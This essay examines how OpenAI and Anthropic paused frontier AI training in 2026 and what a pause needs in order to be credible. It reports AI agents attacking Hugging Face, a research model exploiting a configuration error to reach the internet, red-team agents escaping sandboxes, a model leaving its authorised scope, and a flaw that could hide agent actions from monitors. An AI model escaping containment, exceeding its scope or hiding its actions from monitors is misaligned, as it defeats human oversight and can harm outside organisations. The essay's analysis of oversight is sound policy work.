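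By then OpenAI had already stopped some of its work because of the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The company gave details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the attack, it stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the tasks one by one. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, while smaller training runs continued.

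OpenAI used some of this time to extend its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token (piece of text) it produces and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a substantial amount that suggests the company took the pause seriously.

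The condition for starting the largest run was vaguer. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment", but didn't say how much or what kind. It lifted the hold on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic also paused some work after its models breached real organisations. It said in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

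### The September essay and OpenAI's second pause

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down so that work on preventing harm had time to catch up with what AI could do (Amodei, 2026). He worried that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that more capable agents could do far more damage than those that attacked Hugging Face.

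Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with China and others. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman promised to do the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* points out, though, that Amodei did not mean companies should stop training models.

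Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thought "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. It's hard for a company to delay that long alone. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic, on why many safety researchers feel trapped: if their companies stop, "less conscientious people take their place".

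Eight days after the essay, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that this was the second such pause in three months. During the pause, OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A developer that shelves a release can still train its next model.

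OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, explains the pause. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses. OpenAI says it fixed what the agents found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its ability to shut systems down.

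This is much better evidence than a promise to be careful, because OpenAI looked for failures and published some of them. But it concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may still exist. The repairs also only make it harder for a model to get out, and don't show that the next model won't try.

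The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another outside organisation that evaluates AI safety, had also found several flaws in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

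### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic began to carry out Amodei's first step in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers and office space, and METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

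METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping rival developers, which is a reasonable concern. Still, the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most like to check.

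On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on speed. He also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explained that the company had adopted a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then meet. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

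UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but calls 14 days a start. Anthropic says it has meanwhile fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that over 100 more employees are moving to safety-related work and that smaller-scale research continues.

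By early December OpenAI was training again and Anthropic had not yet started its next big run. The longest of the pauses lasted a quarter as long as the 2023 letter had asked for, and each covered only part of one company's work.

### Did the pauses change how people felt?

Nobody seems to have published data on how any of the 2026 pauses affected public or expert fear. AP-NORC was interviewing Americans from 24 to 28 September, as news of OpenAI's second pause came out. It could compare answers from before and after the news, but with roughly 430 interviews a day, it might miss a change of several percentage points. People who answer a poll early may also differ from those who answer late.

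Without measurements, a pause can plausibly be read in two ways. It may suggest that somebody is in control and willing to give up time and money for safety, or that the danger must be real, because the company wouldn't have stopped otherwise. Amodei encouraged the first reading when he stressed that Anthropic had acted "proactively". Dupré (2026) encouraged the second in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, whose headline also mentioned "Dark Signs Emerging".

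A pause can be evidence both that a company is careful and that it has found a serious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer thinks there's a 50% chance that a company is careful and a 20% chance that it has found a serious problem. A careful company would pause 80% of the time if it had found a serious problem and 10% of the time if it hadn't. A careless company would pause 20% of the time if it had found one and never if it hadn't. When the customer hears of a pause, she should raise her estimate that the company is careful to about 86%, and her estimate that it has found a serious problem to about 71%.

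But if she had already read about the problem in the newspaper, she learns from the pause only that the company is probably careful (an 80% chance, on these numbers). OpenAI's August pause was a bit like this, since the attack on Hugging Face was already public. Anthropic's November delay came without a known incident, so the main news was that its alignment and security had fallen short of its own new standard. That could worry people who had assumed both were fine.

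Companies therefore have much the same reason to keep quiet about a pause as about a failure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month among the risk factors in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, before Amodei publicly presented it as a safety measure. His announcement doesn't seem to have cost the company much. Its shares rose about 7% that morning, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

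### What a pause needs before people can relax

If a company stops work for six weeks and then restarts it unchanged, the danger is the same as before. For a pause to give people good reason to be less afraid afterward, the company has to say why it stopped, so that they know which danger it is addressing. It also has to set a condition for resuming that it could fail to meet. Someone outside the company has to check whether it met that condition, because the company would like to restart either way.

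Italy's restriction of ChatGPT had all three, so it makes a useful comparison.

| Halt | Stated reason | Condition for resuming | Outside check before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Use of personal data, and no age checks | A published list | Yes, by the regulator |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and its next model's hacking ability | More evidence of alignment, with no stated threshold | None announced |
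| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model's unauthorised access to the internet | OpenAI's confidence in its new safeguards | None announced |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Alignment and security below its new standard | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | None announced by early December, though METR has access |

The companies explained clearly why they paused, although the press sometimes muddled their reasons. KQED's headline, for example, connects OpenAI's second pause with agents that had probed government websites, while the company later blamed a configuration error. The companies' conditions for resuming were weak, because a company can always decide that it is confident or satisfied. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests a more precise condition. A model that failed a test of staying within its authorised scope could be required to pass it before release.

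The biggest gap is the lack of outside checking. In its August post, OpenAI said only that it intended to involve external organisations. In October it published its evidence for resuming, three weeks after it had resumed, which was too late for an objection to delay the restart. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run, will see the run begin, or can judge when the security work is finished. That is slightly overstated, because METR's staff may be able to see some of this, and a false statement in a prospectus could get Anthropic into legal trouble. But METR's access would help the public only if METR checked the delay and published what it found.

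A pause could meet all three requirements and still be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

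They are partly talking about different dangers. A few weeks is long enough to patch software, isolate computers and add monitors, which is mostly what OpenAI did. If the repairs hold, people have some reason to worry less about a model escaping from OpenAI's research environment. But nobody has shown that a few weeks is long enough to align a system much more capable than today's. An 11-day pause therefore gives someone who fears human extinction little reason to worry less.

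Anthropic could most easily do better, since its delay isn't over and METR is already working with it. Before it starts pretraining in January, Anthropic could publish the standard it wants to meet and let METR report whether it has. METR would need to be free to report that the standard hasn't been met, and to show enough of its evidence for others to see why.
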